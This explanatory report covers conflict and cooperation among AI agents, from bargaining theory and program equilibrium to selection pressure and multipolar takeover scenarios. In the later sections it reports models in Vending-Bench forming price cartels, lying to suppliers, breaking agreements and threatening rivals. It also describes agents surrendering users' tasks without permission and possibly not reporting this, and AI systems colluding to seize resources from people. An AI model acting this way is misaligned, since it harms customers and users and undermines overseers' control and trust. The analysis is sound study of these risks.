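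In a simple model of this, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to *k* further trades in the next minute as fast traders pass it on. If *k* is 0, the program sells 900 contracts a minute. If *k* is 5, its sales level off at about 1,640 a minute, and if *k* is 10, at 9,000. If *k* is above about 11, they keep growing. As with the two booksellers, the outcome depends on whether each trip round the loop multiplies the quantity by more or less than 1. The booksellers' factors were fixed, but *k* depends on how nervous thousands of traders are at that moment, and when it is near 11, a small error in estimating it would make a forecast badly wrong.

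The main contract lost more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. But individual shares were now in trouble, because many firms' systems had their own automatic pauses and stopped trading at about the same time. Few buyers were left, and some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

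The effect of a pause depended on who paused. The exchange briefly stopped trading for everyone in the same market, which gave buyers time to return. A firm that tested its own safeguard would have found that it worked, but so many firms withdrew at once to protect themselves that they removed the buyers the others were relying on.

The regulators' staff concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a market under stress, especially if the program ignores price, and that such programs and trading algorithms together can quickly drain a market of willing buyers. They didn't claim that every sale of this size would cause a crash. The same company had sold 75,000 contracts in the previous year through a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the one on 6 May.

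It is less clear how far the fast traders were to blame. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised 2014) concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published version reports that the fast traders' buying and selling was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. If so, an observer who had studied them carefully on those days would have known how they would behave but could still have been surprised by the crash. Researchers also disagree about how the selling program traded. One market-data company argued that the program never placed orders designed to sell immediately at the going price, but a later study found that half its orders were of that kind.

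Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the traders who normally acted as intermediaries between buyers and sellers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. An analyst with access to these records could have seen that a hurried sale of 75,000 contracts might overwhelm them. To predict that it would happen at 2:45 that afternoon, the analyst would also have needed to know one company's plans, its program's settings and how many other firms would withdraw at the same time.

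## How agents can settle a conflict, and at whose expense

Agents can avoid a fight without forecasting it if they agree in advance on how to divide what they dispute, or on what to do if they can't agree. Bargaining fails because parties hide information, can't make binding promises or disagree about what is fair, and no single method removes all three obstacles.

### Rules for dividing the gains

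In 1950, John Nash proposed the best-known rule for choosing a deal. Each party works out what it would get without a deal, and the parties then choose the deal with the largest product of their gains over those amounts.

Suppose A and B dispute a good worth 100. A would win a fight 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 in the fight, whoever wins, so without a deal A can expect 50 and B 30. If a deal gives A a share *x*, A gains *x* − 50 compared with fighting, and B gains 70 − *x*. The product of these gains is largest when *x* is 60, and each side then gains 10.

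If both agents accept this rule and agree on the numbers, they have nothing left to bargain over. But each has a reason to dispute the numbers. If A could raise the damage B would suffer in a fight to 20, B could expect only 20 without a deal, and the rule would give A 65. A party therefore gains by being, or seeming, more dangerous, which brings back the problem of hidden information.

Other rules are just as easy to defend. Suppose two companies have ten nights of server time to share and will waste all of it if they can't agree. A night is worth 6 to A's company and 2 to B's.

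| Rule | Nights for A, B | Gains for A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product (Nash) | 5, 5 | 30, 10 |
| Equal gains | 2.5, 7.5 | 15, 15 |
| Largest total | 10, 0 | 60, 0 |

If A's agent claims its share under Nash's rule and B's agent claims its share under equal gains, their claims add up to 12.5 nights and they lose all ten. The agents that Stastny and colleagues trained on different principles of fairness failed in much the same way. One practical advantage of Nash's rule is that A's company gains nothing by pretending that a night is worth only 2. It still gets five nights, whereas the same lie would double its share under equal gains.

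Tossing a coin between the rules may not help either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give the example of the game of Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. A coin toss to decide who swerves looks fair, but neither driver sees it as an improvement if each expects the other to swerve anyway.

### Programs that read each other

A fair division is no use if one party can take the benefits and then cheat. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how computer programs can prevent this. Each party submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

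On the shared server, two companies that both submit this program lose one hour each. If A's company instead submits a program that floods the server, the two texts no longer match, so B's program floods it too and A's company loses two hours. Neither company gains by changing its program, even if the agents meet only once and no court would enforce an agreement between them.

This removes the commitment problem if each side reads the program that will actually run, but it doesn't determine how much each side gets. Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it would get if the others tried to leave it with as little as possible. In the server case, that includes every arrangement in which neither company loses more than two hours on average.

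The program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one party writes it in C++ and the other in Python, the two versions will defect against each other. One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), different programs of this kind also cooperate with one another.

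*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler alternative. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise it runs the simulation and copies the result. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. If B's program always floods the server, A's holds back only 5% of the time, so B's company loses 1.9 hours on average instead of one.

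The method is harder to use with three parties, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines. Each program then has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 1.9 more on average. About 600 simulations would be running ten levels down.

*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* examines how conditional programs might also help when agents have hidden information. An agent that knows of a flaw in its rival's defences could reveal it only if the rival's program rules out exploiting the disclosure.

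Nobody can read a large neural network in this way, but an agent built on one can write a short program and let the program act for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand such programs. They gave models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

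Copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive tried feints but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less later, when they relied on the record of past play. Repetition may therefore explain the cooperation better than readable code does, which makes the experiment weak evidence about agents that meet only once.

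### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

A contract also solves the commitment problem, without requiring agents to read each other's code. It needs terms that both sides understand and somebody to enforce them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can write such terms themselves.

Two agents had to cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each had plenty of chips in its own colour but none in the other's, and had to give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. An agent scored 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if it reached the far corner, and nothing otherwise. Agents could promise to give up chips for each other's moves, but could later break those promises. Across six models, agents failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5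 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. They tested three types:

- Coded: the contract lists the squares each agent will pay for, and the game makes the payments automatically. An agent that can't pay scores zero.
- Natural language: the agents make the same kind of promises, but the record of their conversation serves as the contract. Another language model reads it at each turn and decides whether it covers the move.
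- Points: an agent that reaches the goal gives the other up to 20 points.

Coded contracts raised the agents' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per agent, too few to reach the goal. Agents with coded contracts traded for more of what the contract left out, while those with natural-language contracts made fewer offers and usually cited the contract when they refused an offer. A loose agreement can therefore be worse than none if it leads the parties to think they have finished negotiating.

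On other boards, only one agent needed help. Coded contracts raised that agent's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's score, though both could have gained. In the simplest case, the stronger agent scores 70 alone and the weaker one scores nothing. If the stronger agent pays for one square, it scores 65 and the weaker one can score 75. If the weaker agent paid 10 points in return, the stronger one would end with 75 and the weaker one with 65. Wyse and colleagues report that such mutually beneficial outcomes remained hard to reach, so the stronger agents' principals would have got little or nothing for their help.

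Points contracts were often one-sided. On 39% of the boards where only one agent needed help, just one agent received any points under the contract. On average, stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured 7.4 points more than they gave up.

Each model played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board. None of the models was among the strongest available in 2026. The game also enforced the coded contracts perfectly, which a real marketplace or court might not do.

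### Making failure less costly

Agents that can't agree on how to divide something may still be able to agree on a way to make the failure less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert with newly discovered oil and fear the war that would follow if both insisted on having it. Each country trusts its own representative to bargain well, but the countries can jointly change the representatives' instructions before the talks begin. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it makes at least one country better off and neither worse off, however the representatives would have bargained under their original instructions.

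Suppose two owners' agents are in a dispute over something worth 100. Each side has an even chance of winning a fight but would lose 10 by fighting, win or lose, so a fight is worth 40 to each on average. The owners agree that if bargaining fails, their agents will hold a binding lottery with the same odds, which is worth 50 to each. If the agents bargain exactly as they would have without this agreement, each side gains 10 on average when bargaining fails and loses nothing when it succeeds. If bargaining fails one time in five, each side gains an average of 2 per dispute. The owners can make this agreement without agreeing on a fair split or on how often their agents would have fought.

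*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a similar device called renegotiation. Two programs work out the outcome they would reach by default and, if it is wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both.

The draw has to be binding because the loser gets nothing and could still expect 40 from a fight. The owners also need to know the odds. Suppose A's chance of winning a fight is either 0.8 or 0.4, only A knows which, and the proposed draw gives A a 0.6 chance. A strong A would refuse, because it can expect 70 from fighting and only 60 from the draw. A draw can remove the waste caused by rival ideas of fairness, but the owners must still solve the problems of commitment and hidden information.

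### Why the bargaining must stay the same

The promised gain of 10 depends on the agents ignoring that failing to agree now does them less harm. Suppose B makes a single final offer. If the alternative is a fight, A accepts 41 and B keeps 59. If the alternative is a draw worth 50, A rejects 41, and B can't expect more than 50. The draw makes B's owner 9 worse off, so the owner would have been right to refuse it.

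A draw could also encourage claims that nobody would have fought over. An agent with a 5% chance of winning would lose 5 on average by fighting for the good, so it leaves the owner alone. If it can demand a draw instead, it gains 5 on average at the owner's expense. Principals might also choose tougher agents once a breakdown does them less harm.

One solution is to have each agent treat the draw as worth only 40, even though its owner gets 50. The agents then have no reason to change how they bargain. But A's owner would gain by secretly telling its agent the true value, because the agent would then turn down 41 and get the draw. Each side therefore needs a way to check the other's instructions.

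Another solution changes the payoffs without changing any incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate it with a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing, so the second would never concede without compensation. The drivers agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that their answers will determine what they do and how much they pay each other.

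| What the drivers write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the better choice in each situation stays the same. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each dares one time in six under either set of payoffs. Yet no outcome is worse for either driver, and every outcome is better for at least one. For example, the drivers can reach 5, 3 if the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8.

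If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they actually crash. The agreement reduces the harm, but it has to keep enough risk of a crash to deter both drivers, who would otherwise have less reason to swerve.

This method doesn't work for the fight over 100. Every peaceful split already uses the whole good, so the agreement can't raise one side's payoff without lowering the other's. If the payoffs from those splits have to stay the same, the payoff from a fight must also stay the same, or the incentives would change.

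Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider. If bargaining fails, the agents hold the draw, but each side still gives up 10 to the outsider, who bought the right to this money beforehand. If the outsider expects bargaining to fail one time in five, the right is worth 4, so each owner can receive 2 in advance. The agents still have as much to lose from failure as before, and an agent with a 5% chance of winning still has no reason to make a claim.

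The sale must not affect the bargaining. The outsider must have no influence over the agents, and the owners must not learn the price until the dispute is over. Before the sale, the owners must also not commit to how their agents will bargain, since they could get a higher price by making failure more likely.

All of this assumes that agents will play two games with the same incentives in the same way. That is reasonable for agents that calculate carefully, but less certain for language models, which gave Jensen and colleagues different advice when asked the same question twice. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements much more common in randomly generated games but tended to make it harder to choose between them. If the parties fail to agree on an improvement, they are no worse off than before.

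Some improvements require less trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use certain actions. These would suit parties that can't read each other's programs but would notice a forbidden attack.

### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to extortion. The principal gives its agent an extra goal that the principal doesn't share, so that others can threaten this goal instead of something the principal values. In the earlier example, B could wipe a data set worth 50 to A's company, at a cost of 5 to B's own company. A's company could tell A to treat B burning 5 of its own company's money as being as bad as losing the data. If B threatens to burn the money, A is as likely to pay as before. But if A refuses and B carries out the threat, A's company loses nothing.

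Either threat takes B the same resources and works equally often, so B is no worse off, but it also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat to burn money. To give B a reason, A's company could make its agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the data, but this would backfire if B didn't understand the surrogate goal and threatened the data anyway. For the surrogate goal to work, B also has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money.

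In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. A model succeeded if it gave in to the threat to burn money as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

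Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, and so did a method with three separate prompts. The first has the model check whether it faces a surrogate threat, the second has it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and the third has it respond to the rewritten version. The third prompt leaves out the original threat, so the model can't dismiss it on the grounds that nobody would really get hurt.

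The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The researchers used older models, including GPT-3.5, and let them only give in or refuse. They tested only the target's response, so they didn't find out whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it.

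### Who benefits from commitment

The power to make binding commitments also makes threats more credible. A marketplace could limit this by enforcing only contracts that both sides of a dispute have signed, since few parties would agree to a threat against themselves. But an agent could get round this rule with an accomplice. Suppose carrying out a threat would cost agent B 5. If B has signed a contract to pay the accomplice 20 whenever it backs down, carrying out the threat is cheaper than backing down. The marketplace would have to detect such contracts and refuse to enforce them.

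Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals avoid part of this problem because they don't help either side to win. For the same reason, they don't correct an unfair balance of power. If A would win a fight nine times in ten, the draw gives it the same odds. Each side is still 10 better off than if they had fought, and A would probably refuse worse odds. These are good reasons for B to accept a draw in one dispute, but weaker reasons to sign a contract that applies A's current advantage to every dispute for the next ten years. A contract that expires sooner or updates the odds would be safer for B.

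An agreement between agents may also harm people outside it, as when sellers' agents collude on prices and customers pay more. At the extreme, agents could make a lasting peace with one another that excludes humans.

### When agents should ask before they compromise

Agents can also make peace in ways that leave their own users worse off. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that a negotiating agent shouldn't split the difference if a better deal is possible. Wyse and colleagues hold that agents should cooperate only when both sides benefit, not merely because the other side asked politely.

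An agent can still compromise. A seller who sets a minimum price of $12,000 for her car has authorised any deal above it, and her agent may be right to take $13,000 if holding out for $14,000 would probably drive the buyer away. The losers of the tournament between coding agents gave up their users' whole tasks, which is much harder to justify without permission. Even if surrendering was better than fighting on, their users might have preferred another option, such as dividing the program or dropping a different task.

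An agent could decide when to ask its user by comparing the harm from a delay with the risk of a settlement the user doesn't want. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user would object to giving up a task, and that giving it up against the user's wishes would mean a loss of 50. The expected loss is 10, so the agent should ask if waiting would do less harm than that. For a dispute over a single server slot worth 1, the expected loss would be only 0.2, and asking would probably waste time. An agent biased toward finishing might underestimate the risk, so the user should set the threshold for asking.

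While they wait, the agents could restore one another's access, stop making changes and ask their users how to proceed. They can safely agree to this pause themselves if it is easy to reverse and gives neither side a lasting advantage. The principals should decide the final division if it exceeds an agent's instructions, can't be undone or binds them in future disputes.

However, requiring approval makes an agent's promises less reliable. If the seller can reject the $13,000 her agent has agreed to and ask for $13,500, the buyer has less reason to make the agent a serious offer. The agents could reduce this problem by sending both principals the same terms, which each could only accept or reject by a deadline.

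People can't review every settlement if agents make thousands a day. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) consider this problem in copyright, where agents could negotiate licences for creators and for those who want to use their work. They propose legal rules, technical protocols and institutional oversight that together would apply both before and after agents make a deal. They haven't tested this proposal.

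A binding draw suits advance approval, because the owners can agree to it before they know who will win. For other settlements, they could set limits in advance and inspect a sample of the deals afterwards. They should get the terms of those deals directly from the marketplace or the other side, since an agent that has given up its task may not report this clearly to its own user.

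## What competition selects for in the long run

An owner may replace an agent that settles disputes fairly with one that wins more of them. This is an example of selection pressure, which is any process that keeps or copies some kinds of agent more than others. Training also selects, by strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. Customers then buy the models that do most for them, and companies copy the instructions of successful agents and shut down the ones that lose money.

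Selection can happen without any agent wanting to spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: agents must vary, copies must resemble their originals, and some kinds must spread more than others.

### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose 1% of the agents on a large network flood shared servers, so the odds that a given agent is a flooder are 1 to 99. Flooders do slightly better for their owners, who copy them slightly more often, and this multiplies the odds by 1.01 each round. The odds become even after *t* rounds, where 1.01^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln(99)/ln(1.01), or about 462. If the multiplier is 1.10, flooders make up half the agents after about 48 rounds. With either multiplier, going from half to 99% takes as many rounds as going from 1% to half.

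The calendar time depends on what counts as a round. If companies revise their agents' instructions every day, 462 rounds take about 15 months. If the trait changes only when a developer releases a new model, and that happens twice a year, 462 rounds take 231 years.

An observer could make this forecast without knowing which agent will flood which server on any night. The share of agents that flood servers can rise steadily if flooding benefits the agents that do it on average, even though learning agents may behave chaotically from day to day.

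Chance matters more when a trait is rare. In a standard model from population genetics, a single new agent with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a line that takes over, because its first few copies may disappear by bad luck. But if a hundred developers independently try the same trait, the chance that at least one line takes over is about 87%.

The advantage may also change as the trait spreads. On the shared server, an agent does better by flooding however many others do it, so selection continues until every agent floods, even though every company ends up worse off. In Chicken, with the scores used earlier, driving on is the better move only while fewer than 10% of drivers do it, so selection stops at 10%. In rock-paper-scissors, the most common move keeps changing, and even the direction of change may be hard to forecast far ahead.

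People can counteract this advantage. If the server's operator catches and bans 5% of flooders each round, an advantage of 1.01 becomes 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, and flooding declines. An advantage of 1.10 only falls to 1.045 with the same ban rate, so flooding still spreads. The operator would have to ban more than 9% of flooders each round to make it decline.

### Generations of language-model agents

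Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early test of selection among language-model agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Each agent started with 10 units. In each round, agents were paired, and one could give some of its units to the other, who received twice the amount given. A group of generous agents grows richer, but an agent that takes without giving does better than the generous ones. The best-performing half survived to the next generation, and new agents received advice from the survivors before writing their own strategies. Donors also had information about the recipient's reputation.

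In one experiment, cooperation rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and didn't rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of selection from a model's tendency to rewrite strategies in a particular direction. The agents also had access to the rules of survival, so they could plan for them. Developers have since replaced all three models.

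Pilgrim and colleagues removed that possibility. They had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer one arithmetic problem a round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their instructions, and had no memory, no feedback and no information about the payments. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were a reworded copy of those given to one of the five most profitable survivors.

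The researchers ran three conditions ten times each. In one market, an agent lost 500 for a wrong answer. In another, mistakes carried no penalty, but an agent paid 1 unit for each token, a small piece of text that a model writes. In the third, neutral condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
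|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

In the second market, agents that wrote out their working were right more often but used more tokens, so a charge for tokens removed them, even though nobody paid agents to be wrong. An agent using 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in its fifth round, while one using 160 tokens loses 60 units a round and lasts 17 rounds. By the end, the surviving instructions included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

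Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, though not by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that Sonnet tends to make instructions more careful when it rewords them. Part of the rise to 94% may therefore be unrelated to the fines. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence that selection had an effect, because it went against that tendency.

The ten runs also show that someone who knew only the payment rule could have predicted the shorter answers without knowing which founder would win. Every run with a charge for tokens ended with lower accuracy and fewer tokens than every run with fines. In eight of the ten, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

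The experiment shows that selection on a priced trait can also change an unpriced trait that tends to accompany it. It doesn't show that markets select for conflict, because these agents never dealt with one another. Buyers can correct such a change if they can check the work. The careful agents use 283 more tokens per answer than the silent ones and make 84 fewer mistakes per hundred answers. At a charge of 1 unit per token, they would cost less overall if each mistake cost more than about 337 units.

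In other recent experiments, competing agents change through rewriting or training instead of being replaced. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In a 2025 study by El and Zou, models trained to win an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully.

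### Training against dishonest rivals

Training a model to withstand dishonest agents may also make it more dishonest. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that the company had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

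Some of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system cards, the instructions in an Arena test of Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

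Without the training, Opus 4.8 didn't repeat its predecessor's misconduct, but it fell for scammers more often and negotiated worse deals. At high effort, it ended with $5,787 and Opus 4.7 with $7,971. At maximum effort, they ended with $2,992 and $10,937. The removed training probably doesn't explain all of this larger gap. Andon Labs suggests in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that at maximum effort the model reasoned at such length that it ran out of room more often, had to condense its records and forgot things.

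The training may not explain all the misconduct either. In its statement, Anthropic mentions dishonesty but not cartels or threats. Futurism reported that the earlier Opus 4.6 had already formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs saw similar conduct in Mythos Preview. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it called the next model, Fable 5, a step back towards the earlier models.

Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also began selling goods wholesale to its rivals and offered them discounts only if they kept their retail prices at the level it specified, the Russian business magazine Inc. reported. It threatened those that refused with a price war. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

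GPT-5.6 Sol arranged the first cartel in that series. It persuaded the others not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Undercutting them by one cent would have nearly tripled its profit if three machines had been sharing sales equally and the cheapest then took them all. Opus 5 sold no water overnight and matched the price the next day. Sol then asked the managers of the simulation to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

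Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model so far, based on its own automated tests. A model can therefore do well in a developer's general tests and still collude in a contest for money. However, the models knew that Vending-Bench was a simulation, and a few games are a weak basis for ranking them.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports mixed results on whether profit goes with misconduct. If it always did, competition for customers would favour misconduct. The models' balances are averages over games that each model played alone.

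| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers |

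The most profitable model was also the honest one, so an owner who cared only about money would have had no reason to choose a dishonest one. Among Anthropic's models, however, giving up cartels coincided with lower earnings. Anthropic could accept lower earnings from Opus 4.8 because it decides how to train its own models. It said it was working on training that would restore the business skills without the misconduct. A developer that needed the revenue more might have kept the old training.

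Pressure can also change how an agent behaves without the agent being copied or replaced. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) found in *Claude Coke* that simulated businesses run by agents often went bankrupt, and that the pressure to recover losses could lead the agents to choose different tools, sometimes harmful ones.

### A world of many powerful systems

People disagree about the long run partly because they disagree about how many powerful systems there will be. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* sets out the reasoning of Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects the first AGIs to arrive in a world that already contains many systems almost as good. He argues that many people will be trying to build AGIs and that a slightly worse version of anything is usually easier to make, so someone will probably build the slightly worse version first. The economist Robin Hanson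 also expects progress to spread widely instead of coming in a few large jumps.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that if anyone in such a multipolar world can cheaply copy a digital worker, a human doing the same job can't earn more than the copy costs to run. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. People who own land or shares might still become very rich. This outlook assumes that machines can replace nearly all human work, that copying is cheap and that no system gains control of the others. It also assumes that owners keep their property, which requires somebody to keep enforcing the law.

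Andrew Critch described a worse ending in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, published online in 2021. Companies gradually automate their management, and the most fully automated ones outcompete the rest. They increasingly trade with each other, and this trade becomes too fast and complex for regulators to keep up or for people to tell whether it still benefits them. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air. No single system has to plan this. If one company stopped, another would take its place, so Critch focuses on the process rather than any particular agent.

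To illustrate how fast selection might work, suppose all companies earn 20% a year on their capital. Ordinary companies pay out a quarter of that to human owners and grow by 15%, while a few fully automated ones reinvest everything and grow by 20%. The ratio of automated to ordinary companies' capital then grows by about 4.3% a year, so the automated companies' share of all capital rises from 1% to half in about 108 years.

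Christiano replied to Critch that if AI systems were trying to help their users, they would also help them coordinate. They could warn people where the competition was leading, and help them draft and monitor agreements to stop it. On this view, the kind of catastrophe Critch describes mostly requires AI systems that don't serve their users, which makes ordinary alignment the main problem. In a 2019 essay, Christiano also considered the assumption that people with aligned systems can copy any strategy a rival system uses to gain influence. In the example, human owners could cut their payouts to 1% of capital a year and reinvest the rest, and the automated companies would then need about 549 years to reach half.

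This is a good reply to the claim that competition must leave people behind, but a weaker one to the claim that people will fail to agree. Advice alone wouldn't stop the companies on the shared server from flooding it, and somebody would still have to enforce any agreement their advisers designed. Christiano's answer therefore works only if people have enough power to impose new rules when their systems recommend them, while Critch's argument works only if that power is missing or comes too late.

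### Does selection make agents selfish?

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI systems that deceive, gather power and look after themselves. He reasons that Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection will hold because there will be many different systems, developers will base new ones on old ones, and the more successful kinds will spread. Systems that put their own spread ahead of people's interests will then tend to win. Hendrycks thinks people could counter this by designing agents' motivations carefully, restricting what agents can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

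The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that selection by people is closer to domestication than to natural selection. Breeders selected dogs for obedience, and customers may do the same with AI systems. They agree with Hendrycks that systems copying themselves without human supervision could be very dangerous. In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned of "evolvable AI" in a scientific journal, and Boudry answered that such systems were domesticated.

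Pilgrim and colleagues' results don't fully support either side. The silent calculators spread by doing useless work cheaply, which resembles the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts, although none of them was pursuing its own interest. People had set every rule of that market, so human control of selection didn't guarantee a trait that people wanted. Domestication works when breeders can see the trait they care about and stop breeding from animals that lack it. Buyers of AI systems may be able to see only the price and whether the job appears finished.

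### Losing influence without a fight

People might also lose power even if every AI system does what its owner asks. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, that dependence weakens. The losses reinforce each other because those who gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

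Suppose a government gets 60 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce costs it 30 units, so it has a strong reason to listen. If taxes on wages supply only 5 units and taxes on automated companies supply the rest, the same strike costs it 2.5. People may still have the vote, but they have lost one way to make the government respect it.

The argument depends on three assumptions: AI systems replace people in most roles, formal rights won't hold for long without economic importance behind them, and people don't act early enough. There is some evidence against the second, since many states protect pensioners and children well even though they have little power to strike. But pensioners vote, and working relatives care about both groups. It is less clear who would protect people if nearly all of them had little economic power.

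### One winner, or a deal between machines

Competition can also end when one side wins. Suppose two developers start level, and one doubles its systems' abilities every four months while the other takes six. After two years, the first developer's systems are four times as capable as the second's. If the leader can use its systems to improve faster still, it may become strong enough to stop everyone else, an outcome Bostrom calls a singleton. This requires the lead to grow faster than rivals can copy, buy or steal what produced it, which Christiano and Hanson doubt will happen.

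If one AI system defeated all its rivals, the conflicts between AI systems would end. Whether people did well would then depend on the winner's goals and on who could correct it. A winner that still accepted correction would at least be easier to change than thousands of competing agents, but if it refused, people would have nobody else to turn to for help.

Rival systems might instead make peace with each other at people's expense. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes this in one of its two endings. In that ending, the leading American and Chinese systems no longer share their makers' goals. They propose a treaty under which a new, jointly designed system replaces them both and keeps the peace. The human leaders accept, but the new system pursues a compromise between the two old systems' goals and later kills nearly everyone.

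This bargain has the same logic as any other settlement. Suppose people control 40 units of resources and each of two AI systems controls 30. If the systems fight each other, both lose. If they join forces to take the people's 40, each gains 20 and uses up 10 in the effort, leaving it 10 better off. People could prevent this by ensuring that each system would lose more than 20 in the attempt, for example by keeping a reliable way to shut both down. The scenario therefore assumes that both systems are misaligned, that they can trust each other's commitments and that people have come to rely on them for advice about the treaty itself. Better tools for cooperation between agents would make the second assumption more likely.

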